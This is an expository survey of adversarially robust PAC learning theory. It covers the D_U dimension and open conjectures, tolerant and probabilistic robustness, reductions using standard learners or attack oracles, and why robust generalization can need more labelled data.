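Montasser and colleagues proved that a class H is robustly learnable with respect to U in the realizable setting exactly when a dimension D_U(H) is finite. They define D_U(H) as the largest n for which the graph on datasets of size n has a finite subgraph where, however the edges are oriented, some dataset has adversarial out-degree at least n/3.

| Class and adversary | d | VC_U | RS | D_U | Learnable? |
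|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers, unlimited adversary | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Halfspaces, all but p features corruptible | infinite | p | p | p to 3p | yes |
| Touching pairs | infinite | 0 | infinite | infinite | no |
| Triples that defeat local learners | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

D_U also determines the number of examples up to logarithmic factors. Realizable robust learning needs at least on the order of D_U/ε examples, and a number of order

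(D_U/ε) log²(D_U/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

is enough. For any n above D_U, every finite part of the graph has an orientation with out-degrees below n/3, and a compactness argument extends this to the whole graph. The resulting learner has an expected risk of at most 1/3, which boosting then lowers to ε.

In the agnostic setting, the upper bound is of order D_U/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound carries over from the realizable setting and is only of order D_U/ε, which leaves a gap of about 1/ε, up to the same factors.

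It was not obvious that such a dimension existed, because in 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues had found a learning problem for which no dimension of the usual kind determines learnability. Under their definition, a finite set of inputs and classifiers must be enough to demonstrate any lower bound on a dimension, and D_U meets this requirement.

### Why D_U is hard to compute

One can show that d is at least 10 by listing ten points and 1,024 classifiers that shatter them. Showing that D_U is at least 10 requires listing a finite set of datasets and then proving a claim about every orientation of the edges between them. The cube for ten touching pairs has 5,120 edges and therefore 2^5120 orientations. A simple averaging argument covers all of them at once, but there may be no such shortcut for a less regular graph.

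Upper bounds are no easier, because they require a good orientation of the whole graph, which may have infinitely many vertices and edges, as Ashtiani and colleagues point out. Even confirming that a dataset is a vertex requires knowing that some classifier is constant on each perturbation set, and no finite number of evaluations can establish this if the sets are infinite.

An orientation is also little more than a learner's list of answers, so the definition of D_U is close to calling a class learnable if some learner does well on it. In practice, researchers often use known learners to bound D_U instead of using D_U to show that a class is learnable. For linear classifiers, Montasser and colleagues bounded D_U by citing the number of examples that known learners need. The VC dimension is more useful in this respect because one can often calculate it without considering a learner.

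### Three conjectures

These drawbacks led Montasser and colleagues to conjecture in 2022 how D_U relates to three simpler quantities.

They conjectured that D_U is at most a constant times d. The best general bounds at the time were of order d·d* and v, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026. No learner can bring its expected robust risk below a certain constant with far fewer than D_U examples. Bagging gets below that constant with order d examples, so D_U cannot be much larger than d. D_U can still be far smaller than d, as the table shows.

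Another conjecture is that, for fixed ε and δ, the full-degree dimension determines the realizable sample complexity up to constant factors. This dimension would replace D_U and does not involve orientations. It is the largest n for which the graph on datasets of size n has a finite part in which every example in every dataset has at least one edge. Checking a lower bound only requires looking for these edges. When U(x) contains only x, the full-degree dimension equals d. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed the conjecture as an open problem in September 2026.

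Counting the examples that have an edge does not give a lower bound on the number of errors a learner must make on average, because the count can be much larger than that number. Suppose the perturbation set of one negative example overlaps those of a hundred positive ones. All 101 examples have an edge, but a learner that answers "positive" at every shared point makes an error on only one of them.

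The conjecture is modeled on multiclass learning, where there are more than two labels and no adversary. There, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension, which has a similar full-degree definition, determines which classes are learnable. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proved a 2014 conjecture that the DS dimension bounds the density of the corresponding graph, and so established how the optimal sample complexity depends on the DS dimension. This makes the robust version more plausible, but the proof does not cover graphs whose edges come from overlapping perturbation sets.

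The remaining conjecture is that RS can stay bounded while D_U grows without limit, which would mean that RS does not decide learnability. A large RS requires a complete cube in the graph, like the one for touching pairs. The full-degree condition requires only that each dataset have a neighbour in every position, and a graph can satisfy it without containing a large cube. In multiclass learning, the Natarajan dimension is also based on cubes, and Nataly Brukhim and colleagues showed in 2022 that it does not decide learnability.

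According to *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024), this conjecture was still unresolved in June 2024. The main theorems of the two 2026 papers do not settle it, but they do show that any classes that prove it must have VC dimensions that also grow without limit, since D_U is at most a constant times d.

Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner settled a related question, in which the learner and the classifiers it outputs must be computer programs that always halt. They defined a computable version of RS and proved that its finiteness is necessary but not sufficient for such learning. This is only weak evidence for the original conjecture, because requiring computability can itself make learning impossible. They also constructed classes that can be learned robustly, and that a program can learn when there is no adversary, but that no program can learn robustly.

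## Does a small relaxation of the requirement make robust learning easier?

Bagging can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, but it may need thousands of runs of RERM, and the voting classifier it outputs may lie outside H. Two weaker requirements allow simpler learners. Tolerant learning compares the learner with a less demanding benchmark, and probabilistic robustness lets a classifier misclassify a small share of perturbations.

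### Two radii

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, introduced the first relaxation because the choice of radius is usually somewhat arbitrary. We may believe that small changes to a photograph leave its label alone without knowing exactly how small they must be. In their setting the adversary can move each input by at most r, but the learner competes with the best that H can do at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. If R_r(h) is the robust risk of h at radius r, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier f with

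R_r(f) ≤ min over h in H of R_(1+γ)r(h) + ε.

How much this weakens the requirement depends on the data. In the earlier threshold example, the four equally likely points are negatives at 1 and 2 and positives at 5 and 6, and here r = 1. If γ = 0.4, a threshold of 3.5 has no robust errors even at the larger radius of 1.4, so the learner must still aim for zero robust risk. If γ = 1, the best robust risk at the larger radius of 2 is one half, so a classifier with robust risk one half at radius 1 is good enough.

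This relaxation allows a finite set of points to replace a whole ball. The construction uses a grid so fine that every point of the space lies within γr of a grid point. RERM is run against only the grid points within (1 + γ)r of each example, and it returns a predictor h. A second predictor, f, gives each input the label that h gives to the nearest grid point. If f mislabels some z within r of x, then h mislabels the grid point nearest to z. That grid point is at most γr from z and therefore at most (1 + γ)r from x, so it is among the perturbations of x that RERM includes. The robust error of f at radius r is therefore at most the error of h on the grid points.

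On a line with r = 1 and γ = 0.4, the grid points can be 0.8 apart, so a ball of radius 1.4 contains at most four of them. If each ball contains at most k grid points, the robust loss class has VC dimension of order d log k, so RERM generalizes.

### One run of RERM, then smoothing

In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues gave this grid learner and a simpler, two-step learner for the tolerantly realizable setting, where some member of H has zero robust risk at the larger radius.

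1. Run RERM once at radius (1 + γ)r to get a classifier h.
2. To classify an input z, take the majority of the labels that h gives to the ball of radius γr around z.

Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within r of x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. The small ball lies inside the large ball around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of its volume, where p is the number of dimensions. With p = 2 and γ = 0.5, this fraction is one ninth, so h is wrong on at least an eighteenth of the large ball.

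VC theory says that some finite set of points in the large ball meets every region of at least that size on which a member of H errs. The size of this set is of order d divided by the fraction. Robustness to a finite set again controls robustness to the ball, but here the finite set appears only in the proof, and the learner never has to construct it. The number of examples is of order

( d (log d + p log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ) ) / ε

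up to further logarithmic factors. The grid learner replaces log d with p log p and also works in the agnostic setting, with ε² in the denominator.

Smoothing removes the difficulty behind the original impossibility theorem for proper learners, because isolated errors don't change the majority label over a ball. In the two-input example, smoothing makes all four classifiers positive everywhere. Ashtiani and colleagues call their learners "almost proper" because they output a single member of H with its boundary slightly adjusted.

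### Other tolerant learners

The 2022 paper analyzed perturb-and-smooth, a method common in practice. It moves each training example at random, trains an ordinary learner on the result, and smooths the output. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that the method can fail without tolerance but works with tolerance in the tolerantly realizable setting. They also gave a compression-based learner that needs far less data and covers the agnostic setting, but is much more complicated.

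*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* studies when a learner can be proper, meaning that its output stays in H. Without tolerance, this can be impossible even for linear classifiers. The class of all halfspaces has a finite projection number, so some proper learner succeeds on it for every perturbation map. The paper's counterexample uses only the halfspaces whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. Each of these is positive on part of any origin-centered sphere with radius slightly larger than W, so none is negative on the whole sphere, although a vote among many of them can be. When the perturbation sets are built from patches of such spheres, every proper learner fails.

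Tolerance makes proper learning possible if the class is regular, which roughly means that every point lies in some ball where the classifier's label is constant. Halfspaces satisfy this, and so do classifiers with smooth, compact boundaries. Regularity rules out isolated errors, so a variant of RERM succeeds without smoothing for perturbation sets of any shape and bounded diameter. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* proves a similar result for plain RERM if each error extends over a small ball of perturbations.

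| Tolerant learner | Output | Condition | Main term in the number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | smoothed classifier | tolerantly realizable | d(1 + 1/γ)^O(p) / ε |
| Compression | improper | none | d p log(1 + 1/γ) / ε² |
| Tolerant RERM | member of H | regular class | d p / ε², times a logarithm |
| RERM and smoothing | smoothed member of H | tolerantly realizable | d p log(1 + 1/γ) / ε |

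The bound in the first row is of little use in high dimensions. If the exponent is exactly p, then with p = 10 and γ = 0.1 the factor (1 + 1/γ)^p is about 26 billion, whereas p log₂(1 + 1/γ) is about 35. The table is for Euclidean space, but *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) extends the tolerantly realizable case to any metric space, with a bound that depends on the number of small balls needed to cover the entire space.

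### Tolerance does not make every class properly learnable

Even with tolerance, a learner must in general be allowed to output a classifier outside the class. In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails despite tolerance, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls. They needed a new construction because the errors in the original counterexample occur at particular distances from the inputs, and a smaller test radius can exclude them.

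The new construction gives each classifier its own prime number q. If the classifier is meant to fail on an input x, it is wrong at x + r/q, x + r/q², x + r/q³ and so on. These points come arbitrarily close to x, so the classifier makes a robust error on x at every positive radius, and the gap between r and (1 + γ)r does not matter. The sequences for different primes share no points, so the VC dimension stays at 1, and the guessing game still works as before. The construction does not work against a smoothed classifier, because each sequence has zero volume.

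### What is left of the advantage

When Ashtiani and colleagues introduced tolerance, the best general bound without it could be exponential in d, so a bound linear in d was a large improvement. The 2026 bounds have removed that advantage. A learner that comes within ε of the best robust risk at radius r also meets the tolerant requirement, because the best risk at a larger radius is at least as high. Bagging therefore meets the tolerant requirement with a number of examples that doesn't depend on p or γ, whereas the tolerant bounds include the factor p log₂(1 + 1/γ), which is about 10,600 for γ = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image.

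The 2025 paper left open whether the dependence on p can disappear when γ = 1. This also settles that question for the number of examples needed, but it does not settle whether a single smoothed run of RERM can remove the dependence.

RERM-and-smooth is still simple, since it trains only one classifier and its output stays close to a member of H. However, smoothing adds computation at prediction time because each prediction requires a majority vote over many nearby points.

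### Ignoring rare perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the loss itself. They fix a probability distribution μ over perturbations, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, and a level ρ. A classifier h makes an error on (x, y) only if

Pr over u from μ [ h(x + u) ≠ y ] > ρ.

With ρ = 0.01, a classifier may mislabel up to 1% of the perturbations of x without penalty. The reason for allowing this is that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Robey and colleagues attribute the drop to a few rare perturbations, and they cite evidence that regions of small volume account for most adversarial examples.

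They worked out the trade-off for linear classifiers on two classes with Gaussian distributions. For any fixed ρ above zero, the lowest probabilistically robust risk exceeds the lowest ordinary risk by an amount of order 1/√p, which vanishes as the dimension p grows, but for ρ = 0 the difference does not vanish. This is because a random perturbation in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. In a 3,072-dimensional ball, 99% of perturbations lower a linear classifier's score by less than about 4% of the worst-case drop.

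Robey and colleagues also proved that learning with probabilistic robustness can require far fewer examples than learning with worst-case robustness. They proved this only for a hypothesis class constructed to show the gap, so the result may not hold in general.

### Proper learning against a lazy adversary

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* describes the opponent here as a lazy adversary, which draws a perturbation at random and cannot search for the worst one. Even against this adversary, for each ρ there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under Robey and colleagues' loss when the perturbation sets are balls and μ is uniform.

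The construction uses regions of errors because isolated errors have probability zero under μ. It starts with m positive inputs whose balls are disjoint. In each ball, every classifier labels a shared region of probability exactly ρ as negative. Each classifier also labels a tiny private region as negative in the ball of every input on which it should fail. Its probability of error is then just above ρ on those inputs, while on the others it is exactly ρ, which the definition allows. With ρ = 1% and m = 10, a private region fills less than 0.1% of its ball, yet it determines whether the loss is 0 or 1. No two classifiers share a private region, so the VC dimension stays at 1, but the class can still produce every pattern of errors on the m inputs.

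The difficulty comes from the sudden jump in the loss at ρ, and it disappears if the loss rises gradually. Let q be the probability that h mislabels a random perturbation of x, and let the loss be q/ρ up to a maximum of 1. Minimizing this loss over H then works for every class of finite VC dimension d. Classical theory applies when the same fixed perturbation is used on all the examples, and averaging over perturbations cannot make the class more complex. The loss has slope at most 1/ρ, so it magnifies differences in q by at most that factor. The factor is squared in the bound, so the number of examples grows like d/(ρε)², up to logarithms. The bound becomes infinite as ρ approaches zero, as it must if the worst case is not properly learnable.

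Proper learning also becomes possible if the learner's risk at level ρ is compared with the best risk at a stricter level ρ* below ρ. The learner minimizes the loss at ρ*, and the number of examples grows like d/((ρ − ρ*)ε)². The proof uses a loss that changes gradually and lies between the losses at ρ and ρ*, which both jump from 0 to 1. As with tolerance, this relaxation can be large. Every classifier in the construction above is wrong on at least a fraction ρ of each ball, so the best risk at level ρ* is 1, and any learner matches it.

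Finally, *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* compares the learner's probabilistically robust risk with the best worst-case robust risk in H. Under this comparison, ordinary RERM succeeds with on the order of d/(ρε)² examples, up to logarithmic factors. RERM does not need to know μ, because the bound is the same for every μ fixed in advance. So even where RERM fails against an adversary who searches for the worst perturbation, the predictor it returns can still withstand most random ones.

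### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Measurements on trained networks show the same pattern. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 networks. The table gives its results for the ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack is a standard search method by Carlini and Wagner. The last column is the product of the first and third.

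| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Correctly classified images that withstand 99% of noise | The same as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that separate methods may have little practical use. But their measure excludes images that the network misclassifies without any noise. Robust risk includes every example, and by that measure adversarial training ranks last of the four methods. Adversarial training does better with stronger noise. At a noise level of 0.12, a correctly classified image keeps its label under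 an average of 94.9% of random perturbations after adversarial training, compared with 70.5% after training with noise. Adversarial training still does better at this noise level when all images are included.

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that an attacker searches for the rare perturbations that the definition ignores, as the column for accuracy under attack shows. The original experiments by Robey and colleagues already showed this. On CIFAR-10, their network withstood 99% of random perturbations on 88.6% of test images, but its accuracy under a gradient-based attack was 0.7%, slightly below the 1.3% of an ordinary network. An adversarially trained network scored 82.3% on the first measure and 47.1% under attack.

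The Gaussian example shows how both figures can be true. A linear classifier with a margin of 4% of the radius withstands 99% of random perturbations, but an attacker can move the input by the whole radius straight toward the decision boundary. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a reasonable goal for accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, but not for security. Tolerant learning does not have this weakness, because its adversary may still choose the worst perturbation within r.

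## Can robustness be learned with only a standard learner or an attack program?

Most of the learners described so far call RERM, which few practitioners can carry out exactly. Practitioners usually have one program that trains ordinary classifiers and another that searches for adversarial examples. Both can help build a substitute for RERM, but this increases the number of calls.

### Boosting a standard learner

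A standard learner takes labelled examples and returns a classifier with low ordinary error. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows how to learn robustly with only a standard learner in the realizable setting, if the perturbation sets are finite. The core of the method inflates the sample and boosts as the 2019 learner does, but gets its classifiers from the standard learner. With m examples, the inflated sample has at most m|U| points, where |U| is the size of the largest perturbation set. In each round, the method draws a small random sample of these points according to their current weights and runs the standard learner on it, repeating both steps until the classifier's weighted error is at most 1/3. After on the order of log(m|U|) rounds, the method thins the set of classifiers as before, and their majority vote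 makes no robust errors on the m examples.

This procedure can replace RERM, except that it returns a vote over classifiers. Montasser and colleagues therefore used it in the 2019 boosting learner, which needs RERM as a subroutine. The resulting algorithm has two levels of boosting, each with about log(m|U|) rounds, and calls the standard learner on the order of log²(m|U|) + log(1/δ) times. It needs on the order of d·d*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d and d* describe the classifiers that the standard learner can return. The number of examples does not depend on |U|, because the compression argument depends on the number of original examples, not the number of perturbations. In an earlier reduction, both the number of examples and the number of calls grew faster than |U|.

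Bagging can replace the outer level of boosting. It needs on the order of d* log d* runs of the inner procedure, so the number of calls grows like log|U| instead of log²|U|.

No method can avoid the remaining logarithm. A standard learner may be wrong on a third of the weight in its data. Among the perturbations that every classifier so far has got wrong, the lightest third carries at most a third of the total weight, so in the worst case the next classifier gets all of those wrong too. After T calls, all the classifiers are wrong on the same N/3^T or so of the original N perturbations, and no vote among them is right on these until T reaches log₃ N. For a small colour image with 17^3072 perturbations, that takes about 7,900 calls.

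The learner in this argument is contrived, since its classifiers must be able to err on almost any set of points. But Montasser and colleagues proved that the number of calls must still be of order log|U| when those classifiers have VC dimension 1. In their construction, the reduction has no prior access to H and gets information about it only through the calls.

A logarithm can also be large in practice. With the constants in the proof, each level of boosting takes about 975,000 rounds for such images, for a total of nearly a trillion training runs.

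If the perturbation sets are infinite, the method cannot list the perturbations and the bound on the number of calls is infinite. Montasser and colleagues suggest replacing the list with a sampling oracle, which draws a perturbation of x at random according to given weights and reports the total weight of U(x). This removes the need to store the list, but not the dependence on log|U|. On a computer every perturbation has a finite description, so log₂|U| is roughly the length of that description in bits. The sampling oracle is also a strong assumption, because boosting puts most of the weight on perturbations that earlier classifiers got wrong, and drawing from those weights can be as hard as finding adversarial examples.

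Ordinary training programs are a closer but still inexact match for the standard learner. The theorem requires the learner to succeed on every distribution that some member of H labels correctly, including distributions made up mostly of hard perturbations. Nobody has such a guarantee for training a neural network.

### When no classifier fits every perturbation

Adding all the perturbations to the training set and running ordinary ERM can fail badly when no member of H is right on every perturbation. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) shows this with thresholds. The training set has 100 positive and 100 negative examples, each with 100 perturbations. Of the positive examples, 99 have one perturbation at 0. One negative example has all 100 of its perturbations at 0. Every other point lies well on its own side of 0, so only the label of 0 matters.

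| Label given to 0 | Perturbations misclassified | Examples with a robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 99 | 99 |
| Positive | 100 | 1 |

ERM labels 0 negative because this saves one mistake. Its robust error on the sample is 49.5%, when 0.5% was possible.

An algorithm that Uriel Feige, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire published in 2015 avoids this by giving every example the same total weight. It runs ERM repeatedly and, after each run, shifts weight within each example towards the perturbations that the latest classifier got wrong. In the table's example, the 99 positive examples soon have more weight at 0 than the single negative example, so ERM returns a different classifier.

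Ahmadi and colleagues proved that after 32 ln|U|/ε² runs, a majority vote of the classifiers has robust risk at most 2R* + ε, where R* is the best robust risk in H. With a million perturbations per example and ε = 0.1, that is about 44,000 runs. The factor of 2 comes from the majority vote and makes the guarantee weak when R* is large. If R* is 30%, the bound is above 60%.

Their main application is to patch attacks, in which the attacker covers part of an image with a patch of any design. The number of possible designs is enormous, but a 2022 defence called PatchCleanser reduces the problem to one with far fewer perturbations. It covers parts of the image with two masks. If the prediction stays the same for every position of the second mask, the defence treats the first mask as having hidden the patch. The classifier then only has to be right on all doubly masked versions of the image, whose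 number is polynomial in the image size.

"Multi-robust" in the title refers to groups of data. A classifier with a low average error can still concentrate its errors, for example in consecutive frames of a self-driving car's video. A second layer of boosting gives more weight to the groups with the highest robust error. On the training data, this brings every group's robust error to within about a factor of 2 of the lowest worst-group error that any hypothesis in H achieves. Ahmadi and colleagues present all this as a proof of concept and do not recommend boosting large neural networks.

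### Boosting a learner that is barely robust

Some training methods give a little robustness. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner whose classifiers have low ordinary error but are robust to the adversary on only a fraction β of the data. Standard boosting works if β is above one half, but if β is, say, 10%, a majority vote helps little because most of the classifiers may fail on any given example.

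Their method replaces the vote with a cascade of classifiers that can abstain. Suppose the adversary can move an input x by at most r. Given the perturbed input z, the first classifier h answers only if it gives the same label to every point within r of z. Since x is one of those points, any answer equals h(x), so the adversary can make h abstain but cannot change its answer. If h is constant within 2r of x, it never abstains on a perturbation of x.

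The next classifier trains only on examples for which the adversary can make all the earlier ones abstain, and it handles the inputs on which they all abstain. If each classifier is robust at radius 2r on a fraction β of its own data, each round multiplies the part that no classifier covers by 1 − β, so this part is at most ε/2 after ln(2/ε)/β rounds. With β = 10% and a target robust risk of ε = 10%, the cascade needs 30 classifiers. Errors on unperturbed inputs add up along the cascade, so each classifier's ordinary error must be at most βε/2, which is 0.5% here.

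The doubled radius is necessary when β is at most one half, as the earlier touching pairs show. In that example, the adversary can move two inputs with opposite labels to the same point, and only one input of each pair occurs in the data. A learner can label all the touching points positive or all of them negative, whichever agrees with more of its sample. It then classifies every unperturbed input correctly and is robust at radius r on about half the data or more, but no learner can bring the robust risk close to zero. Blum and colleagues also proved a converse: any successful robust learner at radius r yields one that is robust at radius 2r on nearly half the data, so the two tasks are equivalent in the realizable setting.

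The cascade requires extra computation at prediction time because it must check that h is constant on a whole ball before deciding whether to answer. An attack program's failure to find a counterexample does not prove that h is constant there.

### Learning from an attack program

The methods so far require knowledge of U. According to Locus Lab (2020), a machine learning group at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers had struggled to extend defences beyond mathematically convenient sets such as norm balls, while attacks had become more varied. It may be easier to write a program that produces realistic attacks than to describe them all with a formula.

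*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) therefore gives the learner a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y), and the oracle either returns some z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y or certifies that no such z exists.

One way to use the attack oracle, as in adversarial training, is to add each successful attack to the training set, retrain and repeat. With ordinary ERM, this can take a very long time. Suppose each classifier in H labels one point negative and all others positive, and the only training example is positive. ERM may return a classifier whose negative point is a perturbation of this example. After the oracle returns that point, ERM may choose a classifier whose negative point is another perturbation, and this can continue until the oracle has returned all |U| perturbations. The 2020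 paper proves that for any method with access only to ERM and the attack oracle, there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which the method needs at least |U| attack calls.

A learner that labels everything positive until it sees a negative example would have succeeded at once. Such a learner makes a bounded number of mistakes. An online learner receives one input at a time, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. An opponent may choose the inputs, but some member of H must agree with all the labels. The Littlestone dimension of H, written L, is the smallest mistake bound that an online learner can guarantee. L is at least the VC dimension, and for a finite class it is at most log₂|H|.

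For the class in the last example, L = 1. For a set of 1,024 thresholds, L = 10, although d = 1. A learner that predicts with the majority of the thresholds consistent with the labels seen so far eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten. An opponent who always presents the middle point can force ten mistakes. For thresholds on the whole real line, L is infinite.

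CycleRobust, the simpler of the two main learners in the 2021 paper, cycles through the training examples and calls the oracle to attack the current classifier on each. Whenever an attack succeeds, an online learner receives the perturbation with its correct label and updates the classifier. The process stops after a full pass with no successful attack. In the realizable setting, at most L attacks can succeed, so m examples require at most m(L + 1) oracle calls. The final classifier also does well on new data because it depends only on the examples that were successfully attacked. On the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough.

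L can be much larger than d, so Montasser and colleagues gave a second learner that needs only on the order of d·d*²/ε examples, up to logarithms. It runs CycleRobust on every subset of a certain size from the training sample, which raises the number of attack calls to roughly L·2^(d²d*²). The exponential factor is 2^81 even when d = d* = 3. Montasser pointed out in 2026 that bagging removes this factor. CycleRobust still serves as RERM, but it runs on a modest number of random resamples instead of every subset, so the number of attack calls is L times a polynomial in d and d*.

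### Why the VC dimension is not enough

The factor L remains, and an example with thresholds shows that some such dependence is necessary. Suppose the data consist of a negative example at 0 and a positive one at 1,024, and H contains the thresholds 1 to 1,024. For some unknown s, the adversary can move the negative example to any whole number below s and the positive one to any whole number from s upwards. Only the threshold s is then robustly correct. The training examples contain no information about s, so adding more does not help. The learner has to search for s by calling the oracle, which takes on the order of log₂ 1,024 calls. With infinitely many possible thresholds, no fixed number of calls is enough, even though d is still 1.

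If the learner knew the perturbation sets of the two examples, RERM would solve this problem immediately. Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning when U is known, but when U is unknown and the learner has a perfect attack oracle, the condition is finite Littlestone dimension. It is less clear how many oracle calls a general class requires, because the lower bound in the 2021 paper is only of order log log L, far below the upper bound.

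This condition rules out many standard classes. Halfspaces and neural networks with real-valued parameters include thresholds along a line, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Rounding the parameters makes the dimension finite, but it can still be large. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^32,000,000 functions, so L ≤ 32 million.

### Attacks that can miss

The attack program in most adversarial training is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss and moves the input back into U(x) if it leaves. If PGD finds a misclassified perturbation, the result is as good as a perfect oracle's, but PGD can miss one that exists, so CycleRobust could stop too early. A perfect oracle would also have to prove that no misclassified perturbation exists whenever the attack finds none, which is generally intractable even for simple perturbation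 sets.

With an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues guarantee only that the final classifier resists the same attacker on new examples. Their learner attacks one fresh example at a time, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and stops once a classifier has survived enough attacks in a row. With L = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, 106 attacks in a row are enough. The learner produces at most 11 classifiers, and one that the attacker fools more than 5% of the time survives 106 attacks with probability below 0.95^106, or about 0.4%. The learner needs at most 1,166 examples. The guarantee assumes that some member of H resists the attacker completely, and a stronger attacker may still fool the final classifier.

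A system that keeps learning after release has a broader guarantee. If an online learner receives the correct label after every successful attack, at most L attacks will succeed, even if the attacker changes methods. But a fraud filter, for example, may receive that label much later or never.

### Several kinds of perturbation, or an uncertain one

A classifier may have to withstand both pixel noise and rotations. The general theory treats this as a larger perturbation map, which assigns each example the union of its noise and rotation sets. The worst-case number of examples for bagging stays the same, although the best achievable robust risk may rise. A perfect attack oracle for the union calls the oracle for each kind of perturbation in turn and certifies an example only if all of them do. This oracle does not cover images that are both rotated and noisy unless the union includes such combinations.

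A different problem arises when the adversary uses only one perturbation map, but the learner does not know which. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies learners that know only a family containing the true map. The easiest case is an ordered family, such as balls of unknown radius. In the realizable setting, the learner can seek a classifier that fits the sample at the largest possible radius. In the earlier sample, with negatives at 1 and 2 and positives at 5 and 6, a threshold of 3.5 is robust at every radius below 1.5, so the learner need not know the true radius.

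Lechner and colleagues proved that finite VC dimension suffices here, with a bound of order d·2^d/ε. Bagging removes the factor 2^d, which comes from the 2019 compression argument. A classifier that fits the sample at the largest possible radius also fits it at the true radius. It is therefore a valid output of RERM for the true map, so the bound of order d/ε applies.

Without realizability, an unknown radius can make learning impossible. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely examples, a negative one at 0 and a positive one at 2, and the radius is either 0.5 or 1.5. At radius 0.5, a threshold at 1 makes no robust errors. At radius 1.5, the best robust risk is one half, which a constant classifier achieves. But any classifier that is perfect at the smaller radius must label 0.5 negative and 1.5 positive. At the larger radius, the adversary can then move 0 to 1.5 and 2 to 0.5, so the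 classifier errs on both examples. Every classifier is therefore at least one half worse than the best at one of the two radii.

A perfect attack oracle solves this problem with a single call, by testing whether a threshold of 1 is robust on the example at 0. In general, Lechner and colleagues use binary search to find which radii are large enough, with on the order of m² calls. Finite VC dimension is then sufficient, even if L is infinite. In the realizable setting, it is also sufficient when the norm is unknown, provided there are only a few candidate norms. The learner trains one classifier for each norm and uses the oracle to choose among them.

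The oracle is not enough for every family. Suppose one example is positive at −3 and the other is negative at 3, and the adversary has a separate unknown radius for each. If the two perturbation sets nearly meet, the learner has to locate the gap between them exactly, and no fixed number of oracle calls guarantees that it will. Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the classifier abstain without penalty on perturbed inputs, but not on original ones. The learner trains one classifier as if only the positive example could move and another as if only the negative one could, then answers only where the two agree. This method needs no oracle and gives no wrong answers in this example, but an attacker can make the learner abstain at will.

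## When does robustness need more labelled data, and can unlabelled data replace it?

The 2026 bounds compare robust and ordinary learning on the hardest distribution for each. On some individual distributions, robust learning can still need far more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a very simple kind of data in p dimensions. One labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes at least on the order of √p / log p.

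### Many small errors

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + noise. The unknown vector θ has length √p, and the noise is Gaussian, independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. The positive examples are therefore centred at θ and the negative ones at −θ. The adversary can change each coordinate by up to ρ.

The learner computes the average w of yᵢxᵢ over its n examples and labels x positive when w·x > 0. Multiplying each example by its label gives the negative examples the same distribution as the positive ones, which has mean θ, so w estimates θ.

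Suppose p is a million, σ = 20, ρ = 0.25, and every coordinate of θ is 1, though the learner does not know this. The error rates are then approximately as follows.

| Labelled examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 57% |
| 20 | 0% | 17% |
| 26 | 0% | 0.9% |

After one example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 20. For a new positive example, the signal adds about 1 per coordinate to the score w·x, or a million in total. The noise terms have both signs and mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of about 400,000. The score is therefore usually positive, and the example is classified correctly.

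The adversary's changes add up because it moves each coordinate by 0.25 against the sign of that coordinate's weight. The score therefore falls by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. These values average 16, so the drop is about four million, four times the signal. With 26 training examples, the weights are less noisy and their absolute values average only 3.2. The drop is then about 810,000, which leaves enough of the signal to classify correctly.

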